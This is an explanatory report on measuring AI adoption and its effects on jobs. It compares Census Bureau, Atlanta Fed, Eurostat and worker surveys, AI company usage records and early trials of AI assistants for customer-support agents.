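If every large firm adopted AI, the share of firms using it would rise by only two percentage points, but the share of workers whose employer uses it would rise by 28 points. This second, employment-weighted rate still doesn't measure how many workers use AI themselves. Before the large firms' adoption, 48% of workers would be at firms that use AI, but if half the staff at each of those firms used it, only 24% of workers would be users.

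The American economy is about as lopsided as the invented one. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with the rates Willison calculated from six surveys ending in early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms that said they used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

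Weighting each size group's rate of AI use by its share of jobs gives about 34%, compared with 23% when every firm counts equally. The true employment-weighted rate is probably higher, because this calculation treats a firm with 250 employees like one with 250,000. Among small firms, reported use varies little with size, at 23.3% for firms with one to four employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine.

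Rates for large firms are less reliable because they rest on few replies. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies cutting back on AI, with the rate among firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the new wording, the rate for firms of this size rose steadily from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

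AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. In the survey ending 3 May 2026, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. A single survey is a poor guide to any one industry's rate. In three consecutive surveys, the rate for health care and social assistance rose from 24.8% to 27.6%, then fell to 24.6%, and the fall coincided with the change of name.

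### What businesses use AI for

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. It pooled about 117,000 replies from all six panels, giving the most detailed official picture of how American businesses use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50–60%.

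Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of 15 business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common (52% of users), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Users were least likely to have AI in distribution, production and sourcing. This fits the large jump in reported use when the Bureau stopped asking only about AI used to produce goods and services.

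The Bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms said they did, compared with 18% that reported using AI as a firm. At least 5% of all firms therefore have workers who use AI although the firm didn't report using it. The true figure is higher, because some firms use AI in a business function without any worker using it for tasks. For example, an online shop could have a chatbot that answers customers while its staff don't use AI.

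Workers used AI mostly for writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two-thirds of firms said they used AI only to help people with existing tasks. Among firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number.

The supplement also asked how AI had affected the business's total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers with those from the first supplement, two years earlier.

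| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes the 2% as a share of firms, but it appears from the earlier figures to be a share of firms that use AI. In early 2024, only about 5% of businesses used AI, yet 5.4% of answers reported an effect on employment. Unless nearly every user had changed its staffing because of AI, the Bureau must have asked only AI users. If it did the same with the later question, about 0.4% of all American businesses cut jobs because of AI.

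That is weak evidence of harm to workers, though it can't rule out larger effects. Each firm counts once, so a bank that cuts 5,000 jobs adds no more to the 2% than a café that cuts one. Companies may not want to blame AI for job losses, or may blame it for cuts they would have made anyway. Businesses that don't use AI can also lose customers to rivals that do, and then cut staff.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in changes such as training and new workflows, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. After they accounted for both factors, workers' own use of AI had no significant link with job cuts. This suggests that jobs are more at risk when a company reorganises around AI than when its staff adopt chatbots on their own. But this is only a correlation, and a company might both buy AI and shed staff to cut costs. Businesses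 that used AI more widely were also doing better commercially, which could mean that AI helps or that successful firms can afford more of it.

### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys business executives every month. In November 2025 it asked 1,032 of them about AI and estimated that firms using AI employed 78% of the labour force. The Census Bureau's rate for the end of 2025 was 18%. Allen set out to explain the difference.

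He ranks the way the surveys sample and weight firms first. The Atlanta Fed weights its answers by employment, while the Bureau's headline rate counts each firm once. Large firms use AI more, and firms with 250 or more employees made up 27.4% of the Atlanta Fed's sample but 2.2% of the Bureau's. He ranks the wording second, what the person answering knows about the firm third, and the pressure people may feel to report using AI last.

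The Bureau published an employment-weighted rate a few weeks after Allen's note, which makes it possible to check how far the first explanation goes.

| Measure, late 2025 | AI use rate |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau, each firm counted once | 18% |
| Census Bureau, employment-weighted | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed, large language models only, employment-weighted | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed, any kind of AI, employment-weighted | 78% |

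Weighting by employment is the best-measured cause of the 60-point gap, but it explains only 14 points, or about a quarter. The mix of small and large firms in each sample can't explain much of the remaining 46 points, because employment weights already adjust for it. Even for very large firms in the three sectors that use AI most, the Bureau's employment-weighted rate is 60–70%, which is below the Atlanta Fed's rate for the whole economy.

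Wording probably accounts for a large part of the differences between the surveys' results. The Bureau asks one general question about the past two weeks. The Atlanta Fed asked about seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for processing data, and an executive who goes through such a list may remember software that a general question wouldn't bring to mind. When the Bureau changed a few words in its question, its reported rate of AI use rose by about six percentage points from a base of 10%. Allen adds that businesses may still take the broader version to mean substantial use.

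Differences in how broadly the surveys define AI can't fully explain the gap either. The Atlanta Fed's 54% covers only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, yet it is well above the Bureau's 32% for AI of any kind. The surveys must differ in who answers or in how readily they say yes.

Executives are more likely to know what happens across a company than whoever answers the Census Bureau's emailed survey. But most people who don't know seem to say so, and 10–11% answered "do not know" in late 2025, which limits how much of the difference between the surveys a lack of knowledge can explain. The results also depend on who agrees to answer. Executives who take part in a regular central bank survey may run more modern companies than average, and the Bureau heard from only a tenth of the businesses it contacted. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

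Pressure to report AI use is the explanation with the least evidence. Allen thinks this pressure has reversed. When ChatGPT was new, companies worried about security, and staff may have played down their use. Now a chief executive may want to look up to date, which would raise the Atlanta Fed's rate more than the Bureau's.

When researchers surveyed workers in the same month, about 41% said they used generative AI for their jobs. In the Bureau's supplement, firms where any worker uses AI for tasks account for 41% of jobs. Both figures could be right only if every employee of those firms used AI. Either many businesses don't know that their staff use it or workers overstate their use. The Atlanta Fed's 78% is easier to reconcile with the workers' answers, because only about half the staff at those firms would need to use AI. The share of workers whose employer has at least some AI in use is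 therefore probably well above 32%. Allen treats 78% as a good upper bound on the share of people with access to AI tools at work.

Other surveys of large companies or executives give similarly high rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, according to nearly 6,000 executives. An earlier comparison in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found a rate of about 9% in the Census survey and 72% in one by the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed whoever was easy to reach and included too many large corporations. In payment records from Ramp, a provider of company payment cards, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses.

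### Europe and the OECD

Every year Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys businesses with at least 10 employees. It gives them a list of technologies, such as speech recognition, machine learning and software that generates text, and counts a business as an AI user if it uses at least one. By this definition, 20.0% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. A European Commission briefing in October 2026 put the figure at about three in ten, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a news article written with the help of AI.

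Britain's Office for National Statistics asks about AI in a fortnightly survey that includes the smallest businesses. About 23% of businesses said they used some form of it in late September 2025, compared with 9% two years earlier. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects national figures like these and puts the average for its members at about 20% in 2025. Countries ask different questions, which affects that average.

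These rates look close to the American one, but small differences between them mean little because the results depend on how the question is worded. In September 2025, 23% of British businesses reported using AI, against about 10% of American ones. Two months later, after the Census Bureau had changed its question, the British rate was only a third higher, though businesses' actual use of AI had changed little in either country.

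The American rate would rise only slightly if it left out businesses with fewer than 10 employees, as Eurostat's does, because the smallest American firms report almost as much AI use as those with 10 to 49 employees. Eurostat's rate also leaves out banks and insurers, which are among the heaviest users of AI in the American data, so Europe looks further behind than it would in a like-for-like comparison. But Eurostat's list of technologies may raise its rate, because a firm that ticks one item might have answered no to the Bureau's general question about the past two weeks.

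### Do businesses know what they will do next?

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. BEA's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compared these answers with actual use half a year later. TechInformed reports that businesses' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Use later grew faster than expected, and then the gap between expected and actual use narrowed. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

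BEA's economists suggest that businesses were learning to judge what AI could do for them, but they want a longer run of data before drawing conclusions. More recent figures already weaken that suggestion. In spring 2026 Bonney and colleagues reported that about 22% of businesses expected to be using AI by the autumn. The actual rate in early October was 24.6%. BEA also found that businesses in finance and professional services, where AI use is common, had underestimated its growth.

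The number of businesses that expect to use AI can match the number that later use it even if many individual predictions are wrong. If a hundred firms drop their plans to use AI and another hundred adopt it without having planned to, the total is right but two hundred firms were wrong. The Bureau could test how well individual businesses predict, because the same business stays in the survey for about a year.

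Survey results from before and after November 2025 aren't directly comparable because the question changed. Under the old question, about 14% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). About 19% said they were using it in March 2026. This gap doesn't show that businesses underestimated their future use, because the 14% referred only to using AI to produce goods and services.

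BEA's study found a weak match between the motives of firms that used AI in 2016–2018 and later outcomes. Productivity grew faster in industries where more firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Industries where more firms had wanted to automate tasks used more capital and bought fewer services from other businesses, but labour's contribution to their output growth didn't fall significantly. BEA's economists caution that the data are thin. The AI of 2016–2018 was mostly software that made predictions or recognised images, so these results offer little evidence of how chatbots and agents affect workers.

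### What a yes-or-no rate leaves out

The right rate depends on the question.

| Question | Best figure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many US businesses use AI? | Census Bureau survey, by firm | 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| How fast is use growing? | Census Bureau survey, within one wording | From 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 |
| How many people work for a business that uses AI? | Employment-weighted surveys | 32% (Census Bureau) to 78% (Atlanta Fed), late 2025 |
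| How many workers use generative AI for their jobs? | Surveys of workers | About 41% in November 2025 |
| How many EU businesses with 10 or more employees use AI? | Eurostat | 20.0% in 2025 |

None of these figures measures how much firms use AI. A firm where one person asked a chatbot to shorten an email and a firm that has handed its customer service to AI agents both count as using AI. If a quarter of firms use AI this year and the same quarter use it ten times as much next year, the rate stays at 25%, though the effect on output and jobs could be very different. The rate also becomes less useful as it rises, because once nearly every business uses AI, it can't rise much further even if use keeps growing.

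An industry where many firms use AI lightly may gain less than one where a few use it for most of their work. But economists who study pay and productivity by comparing industries with high and low AI use treat every one-point difference in the share of firms using AI as equivalent. The supplement's count of business functions is a better measure than a yes-or-no question, though it counts using AI for an occasional marketing slogan the same as automating a whole campaign.

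Other surveys are meant to measure how much businesses use AI. The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often businesses use it and what they spend on it. In the United States, the Census Bureau plans to repeat its AI supplement and move three questions into the regular survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). Those questions would cover generative AI, the effect of AI on the number of employees, and its effect on new employees.

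The question about new employees is the most useful addition for workers, because an employer can respond to AI by not hiring, which a question about job cuts may miss. But the Bureau would ask it only of businesses that say they use AI, leaving out firms that have stopped hiring because they expect to use AI later and the growing number that don't know whether they use it. Unless the Bureau publishes the answers weighted by employment, a hiring freeze at a company with 100,000 staff will count the same as one at a company with five.

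## Worker surveys, labour statistics and usage records

Business surveys show which firms use AI, but not which of their workers do, how much time those workers save or what they earn. Surveys of workers ask about AI use and time saved. Official labour surveys cover pay and hours but don't ask about AI. AI companies know what people ask their models to do, but rarely know those people's jobs or pay. In the United States, no source yet combines all of this for a large sample of workers.

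### The Real-Time Population Survey

The economists Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin have run the Real-Time Population Survey since 2020. With David Deming, they added questions about generative AI in August 2024, and they now repeat the survey every quarter. Allen considers it the best source for the share of workers who use generative AI at work.

Each round of the survey described in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64, of whom roughly 3,700 have jobs. The survey company Qualtrics recruits them from an online panel of about 15 million people and pays them between $1.65 and $2.75 each. The economists drop people who rush through the questions or look like bots, then weight the remaining answers to match the population by age, education, income, occupation and other characteristics.

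People paid to answer online surveys may use AI more than others. To check for such biases, the economists copied many questions from the government's monthly household survey, often word for word. Their results were close to official figures on industry, job tenure and working from home, which they had not used to select or weight the sample. Their estimate of ChatGPT use also matched a 2024 survey that recruited people from random postal addresses. These checks make a large bias less likely, though AI use has changed a lot since 2024.

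The survey defines generative AI, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asks workers whether they use it for their job. The table draws on Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026).

| Round | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Time saved, as a share of all work hours |
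|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 2.2% |

Each round surveys about 3,700 workers, so the rate can move by about two points between quarters by chance. The rise from February to May 2026 is therefore weak evidence of growth, but the ten-point rise over the year to May is far too large to be chance. The survey may understate the true rate because some people don't realise that software they use contains generative AI.

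Many workers who use generative AI for their job do so only occasionally. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used it for their job, but 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it every day.

Bick and colleagues also ask what people use generative AI for. They show each worker the ten most important activities for their occupation, taken from O\*NET, a Labor Department database of what people do in each job. Workers tick the activities they do, then those they regularly use AI for. In the four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, 81% of computer programmers and 80% of chief executives used generative AI at work, compared with 8% of receptionists and 5% of animal caretakers. But no activity had an AI-use rate above 70%, and most were below 50%.

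Occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI. Some people use it for most of their work, while colleagues with the same duties don't use it at all. Studies that compare occupations average these people together, so they could miss a pay gain that goes only to AI users.

### Why other surveys give different rates

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives 55% for March 2026, based on the short Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. Both rates are higher than Bick and colleagues' 45%, but the surveys' rates for frequent use are nearly the same.

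| Survey | Date | Broadest measure | Recent or frequent use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | November 2025 | 41% | 35% in the past week | 12% |
| Gallup | Late 2025 | 46% | 26% a few times a week or more | 12% |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | 55% | About 39% in the past week | About 13% |

The Census Bureau publishes how often people use AI as a share of those who have used it at work, and the last row of the table converts these figures into shares of all workers. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* reports that another survey, by Hartley and co-authors, found 36% of workers using generative AI in December 2025. Allen reports that a third of those used it daily, which is again 12% of all workers.

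The broadest measures differ mainly because their questions are worded differently. A nurse who asked a chatbot two questions last spring counts as a user for Gallup, but might answer no when asked whether she uses generative AI for her job. The Census Bureau, like the Atlanta Fed in its survey of executives, gives people a list of tasks. The Census list has 11, from writing to managing supply chains, and probably raises the reported rate of AI use. The bureau's definition of AI also includes voice recognition and machine learning, so dictating a letter could count.

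The surveys also cover different people. Gallup polls employees of organisations, including those over 64, while Bick and colleagues include the self-employed but stop at 64. Gallup recruits its panel at random and has much larger samples, with 23,717 employees in February 2026 (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Both surveys found the same rate of daily AI use in late 2025, which is some reassurance about Bick and colleagues' paid online panel.

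Two other surveys produced figures far below 41%. The Federal Reserve first asked about generative AI at work in its annual household survey in October 2025 and found that one in four workers used it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Goldschlag cites a Pew Research figure of 21% for the same year. The share of workers who use AI at all is therefore still uncertain by tens of percentage points, though the share who use it daily looks fairly well established.

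The Census Bureau's figures are not comparable over time either. In June 2025 it asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, at work or elsewhere, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% said yes. Comparing that with the 55% of workers in March 2026 would wrongly suggest that use had stalled.

### How much time workers say they save

Bick and colleagues ask people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as saving nothing. By May 2026 the average saving was 2.2% of all work hours, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. Since 39% of workers had used it that week, that works out to a little over two hours per user.

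If workers turned all of that time into output, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than it would be without generative AI. But AI's contribution to a year's productivity growth depends on how much the saving increased during that year. Between May 2025 and May 2026 it rose from 1.8% to 2.2%, an increase of a little under 0.4 points. Productivity grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so time savings could explain at most about a sixth of that growth, if the reports are accurate. The real contribution is probably smaller, because some saved time goes on breaks or shorter days. On the other hand, the figure leaves out AI that does a job without an employee using it, such as a chatbot that answers customers.

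FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) adds that workers used generative AI for 6.3% of their work hours. Together with the 2.2% of hours saved, this implies that, for every 100 hours worked, the work done with AI took 6.3 hours instead of 8.5, a cut of about a quarter.

The Census Bureau asked almost the same question and got similar answers.

| Time saved in the past week | Share of workers who used AI at work that week |
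|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |
| None | 10% |
| AI took extra time | 3% |

If "more than four hours" counts as five, the average user saved a little under two hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving is about 1.8% of a 40-hour week. The two surveys' results are consistent, but both could be wrong because respondents had to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

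Workers' guesses about the time they save could be wrong in either direction. Someone who used AI to make slides that nobody needed, and that they would not have made otherwise, may report three hours saved. A programmer who saves 15 hours falls into the same survey group as one who saves five. Nobody asks about the time colleagues spend correcting a poor AI-written report.

Gallup asks about productivity instead of hours. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Kemp (2026) found in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 90% of people who used AI for seven or more purposes reported a gain, compared with 45% of those who used it for one or two. Kemp points out that people who find AI useful also find more uses for it, so this doesn't show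 that wider use causes the gain.

### What official labour surveys can and cannot record

Suppose an insurer pays a claims clerk $1,000 for a 40-hour week. She starts using AI to draft letters, which saves her four hours a week. She leaves two hours early on Fridays, spends the other two chatting, and now mostly checks letters instead of writing them. Four BLS surveys could include her.

| Survey | What it would record | What it would miss |
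|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households | A claims clerk who works 38 hours, if she reports leaving early | Her use of AI and her new duties |
| Current Employment Statistics, a monthly survey of payrolls | A job in insurance with 40 paid hours and $1,000 of pay | Her occupation, her use of AI and her shorter week |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a yearly survey of employers | A claims clerk who earns $25 an hour | Her hours, her use of AI and her new duties |
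| American Time Use Survey, a diary of one day | More time at home, if her diary day is a Friday | What she did at work |

None of the four would link her shorter Friday to AI. If her employer had instead cut a clerk's job, the payroll survey would record one fewer insurance job, but not the reason.

The household survey comes closest to what researchers need, because it asks the same people about their occupation, hours and pay. But it doesn't ask about AI, and its sample is small. It reaches more than 65,000 households a month, which yields about 40,000 workers aged 18 to 64. Computer and mathematical occupations make up about 3.4% of American jobs, so the sample would include about 1,400 of these workers. If a tenth were aged 22 to 25, there would be about 140 of them. If 5% of people like them were unemployed, the survey could easily show a rate anywhere from 1% to 9% in a given month.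 BLS asks only a quarter of the sample about pay each month, so estimates of young computing workers' wages would rely on about 35 people. Goldschlag concludes that the survey is unsuitable for studying such groups.

About nine in ten households took part in the survey in the early 2010s, but fewer than seven in ten did by 2025. BLS adjusts for differences in age, sex and race, but it can't adjust for differences in AI use, which it doesn't measure. The government shutdown also stopped the interviews for October 2025, so that month is missing. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* warns that funding cuts are undermining the agency's ability to provide reliable data.

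The payroll survey is much larger, but it doesn't record workers' occupations, so an accountancy firm that replaced ten junior accountants with ten salespeople would look unchanged. The occupational wage survey does record occupations, but it comes out once a year, each release pools three years of replies, and it doesn't follow individual workers from one job to the next.

The time-use survey could show whether people who save time at work go home earlier, which is hard to see in employers' records. But it counts work mostly as a single activity, so an hour spent writing a report looks the same as an hour spent checking one that AI wrote. Fewer than 10,000 people take part each year, too few to study most occupations.

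Changes within a job are the hardest to see in official figures. The government last revised its list of occupations in 2018 and plans the next revision for 2028. Until then, statisticians have to fit new kinds of work, such as supervising teams of AI agents, into the old categories. Even after the revision, a programmer who used to write code and now reviews what AI writes will still be counted as a programmer. If AI takes over an occupation's best-paid tasks and new tasks replace them, the figures won't show the change as long as the occupation's size and average pay stay the same.

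### New questions and layoff reports

Federal agencies have started to ask about AI, but not in the surveys that track jobs and pay. The Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve ask workers about it in household surveys on general living conditions. The Census Bureau has also asked businesses twice about AI's effect on staffing, in supplements to its fortnightly survey, and plans to ask regularly. According to Goldschlag, the bureau's annual business survey for 2025 will also ask firms what they spend on AI, a question the Foundation for American Innovation had called for.

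BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) describe how much of a job AI could do, not whether anyone uses it. The Census Bureau (2026), which runs the monthly household survey for BLS, announced in October that it would present updates on modernising the survey. The modernisation would be a good time to add a question on AI.

A bipartisan group of senators has asked the statistical agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that result directly from a business's use of AI. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Since March 2025, New York has required employers to say in their mandatory mass-layoff notices whether automation is a reason.

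Such reports would at least count people, which the Census Bureau's survey does not. But they would rely on the employer's explanation, and a company that bought AI tools, lost a large customer and cut 200 jobs could truthfully give either reason. Goldschlag expects such answers to get less reliable over time, because the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from those of its other changes.

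### How AI companies match conversations to jobs

AI companies can measure AI use from their users' conversations instead of surveying people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Software compares each anonymised conversation with O\*NET's descriptions of work tasks and assigns it to the closest one. Anthropic then adds up the tasks for each occupation. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) count five sets of data from the index, covering December 2024 to February 2026. The last three distinguish ordinary users from businesses that build Claude into their own software.

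In the first set, software development and writing made up about half of all use. That is a share of conversations, which can differ a lot from the share of workers. Suppose 60 people use AI for coding and have ten conversations a week each, while 120 use it for customer service and have two each. Coding then accounts for 600 of the 840 conversations, or 71%, although twice as many people use AI for customer service.

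The software also has to infer the purpose of a conversation. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks AI to analyse data for a research project. O\*NET would treat this as research, but software that has only the conversation to work from may assign it to data analysis, which O\*NET doesn't list among an economics professor's activities. Editing is subject to the same problem. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing as a separate activity. Lawyers and managers often edit, but O\*NET treats that as part of drafting contracts or preparing reports.

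The table shows each source's most common activity and how the others rate it, as a percentage of all AI use in that source.

| Activity | Workers' survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| Gathering information | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

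Across 332 activities, the correlation between any two of the four sources is below 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. ChatGPT and Claude agree much better when the activities are grouped into 37 broad types, but Copilot still differs from both. OpenAI classifies single messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations. People taking the workers' survey can choose only from ten activities picked for their occupation, so its 0.1% for editing is surely too low. The survey is still the better guide to which occupations use AI, since it starts from the person's job.

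### How the choice of platform distorts the picture

Economists often use AI usage records to rank occupations by how much AI affects them, then check whether jobs or pay changed more in the highly ranked ones. Yin and Ogut tested whether it matters whose records economists use. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations among Claude's ordinary users and 52% among businesses, but 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations.

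Yin and Ogut rebuilt a published ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, which relies on Claude conversations, ten times. They used data from different dates, from Claude's ordinary users and business customers, and from Copilot. Each time, they estimated how employment in the more exposed occupations had changed since 2022, using the same method and census data on 13.1 million people. A standard increase in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data on Claude's ordinary users, and 0.22 points with the latest. With data from Claude's business customers, greater exposure went with a rise in employment.

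Adjusting each occupation's score for how over- or under-represented it is on the platform shrank the estimated effect by 93% for Claude and 42% for Copilot. The Copilot effect was still statistically significant, but the Claude effect was indistinguishable from zero.

This is a serious problem for studies that treat conversation records as a fixed measure of AI's reach, but Yin and Ogut's adjustment may go too far. Programmers are over-represented on Claude partly because they use AI more, which the ranking is supposed to capture. In Bick and colleagues' survey, about 80% of programmers use generative AI at work, roughly twice the rate for all workers. Computing's share of Claude conversations is more than nine times its share of jobs. Heavier use by each programmer explains some of that difference, as does coding by people who aren't programmers. The rest comes from programmers preferring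 Claude to other products, which has nothing to do with how much AI affects their jobs. The adjusted and unadjusted estimates are therefore best read as a range, as Yin and Ogut present them.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is OpenAI's study of organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large employers. It linked employees' accounts to their job titles rather than guessing their jobs, and software sorted the titles into broad functions and levels of seniority. The study covered 1,764 organisations six months after they adopted the product, and about 17 million messages. For 973 of the organisations, software also classified what each message was for.

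Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. Writing, communication and summarising information were the most common uses. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025.

That growth is hard to see in surveys. The share of workers using generative AI rose only from 35% to 43% between May 2025 and February 2026, and the average user's weekly hours with it have stayed flat in Bick and colleagues' data. People may be getting more done in each hour, or the models may be writing longer answers.

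The OpenAI study leaves out personal accounts, smaller business plans and every rival product, so a bank that uses Copilot counts as a non-adopter. Many users have no usable job title, and OpenAI recorded titles only once, so the data miss promotions during the period. The public companies in the sample are larger, more valuable and spend more on research than others. OpenAI's records could show who uses AI most within such companies, but they don't include those people's pay.

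Conversations also don't show whether someone has handed work over to AI. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) instead compares O\*NET's tasks with about 888,000 files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each file contains instructions for AI agents to carry out a task repeatedly. Better-paid occupations matched the files more closely among those that usually require a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely among those that require a master's degree or more. Writing such a file takes more commitment than typing a question. But people who publish files on GitHub are mostly technical enthusiasts, and a file for a nurse's task may come from a programmer who has never worked in a hospital.

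### Proposals to connect AI use with pay

Goldschlag's essay for the Economic Innovation Group makes 11 recommendations, most of which build on data the government already has. The most ambitious would add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from the records employers file for unemployment insurance. The indicators cover millions of workers and show, about three quarters later, who was hired, who left and what they earned. Goldschlag proposes taking occupations from tax returns, where people state their occupation, or having states collect them from employers, as Washington state has begun to do.

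The Census Bureau could then match these records to its business surveys and compare workers' earnings at firms that use AI with earnings elsewhere. This would be a large improvement on comparing industries or occupations, and the matched data would cover enough people to study young programmers. But it would show whether a worker's employer uses AI, not whether the worker does. Most states also record quarterly earnings without hours, so researchers couldn't tell a pay rise from overtime.

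Goldschlag also suggests that AI companies share customer lists with the statistical agencies, under the same privacy rules as other official data. The agencies could then identify firms that pay for AI and measure how much each one uses, without relying on survey answers. The data would cover only customers of the companies that agreed. Goldschlag also wants the companies to adopt a common method for matching conversations to tasks. This would make their records easier to compare, but their users would be no more typical of the workforce.

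Other recommendations would give faster information on jobs. The monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which covers hiring and layoffs, could include a question on whether employers use AI. Employers must report new hires to their state within 20 days, and adding those reports to the workforce data would show changes in hiring sooner. Both changes would give more information about whether firms are hiring fewer people than about whether workers are paid more.

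The simplest recommendation, adding questions on AI to the monthly household survey, may also be the most useful for studying pay. The survey included questions about computers at work between 1984 and 2003. With AI questions added, it would record each person's AI use, occupation, hours and pay. The sample would be too small to study narrow groups, but large enough to compare AI users with non-users across the whole workforce. Researchers in Germany have already linked a survey of workers' AI use to administrative records.

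The earlier questions on computers also show how easily the answers can be misread. The economist Alan Krueger used them in 1993 to show that people who used a computer at work earned 10–15% more than similar people who didn't. Four years later, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium in German data, but also found one for people who used pencils. Employers give computers, and now AI tools, to people who would earn more anyway. The household survey interviews people at the same address again a year later, so researchers could use it to track how the same people's pay changed after they started using AI. That would remove differences between people that don't change over time, but not the effect of employers giving their most promising staff both the new tools and the biggest raises.

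## Experiments on AI and the speed of work

It is hard to isolate the effect of AI tools with a survey when employers give the tools to their most promising staff. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets a tool, or which tasks people may use it for. Promising staff are then split about evenly between the groups, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck comes from the tool. A trial also measures how long work takes without AI, which survey respondents have to guess.

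Companies often give a tool to some staff before others. Economists can then use difference-in-differences, with the staff who are still waiting as the comparison group.

### The early trials

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known study of a staggered rollout. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

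Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. They handled more chats at once, and their chats were 3.7 minutes shorter on average. Customer satisfaction barely changed. The 15% estimate adjusts for each agent's usual performance and experience. Adjusting only for month and location gives a gain of 24%, because agents who got the tool were already better than those who never did.

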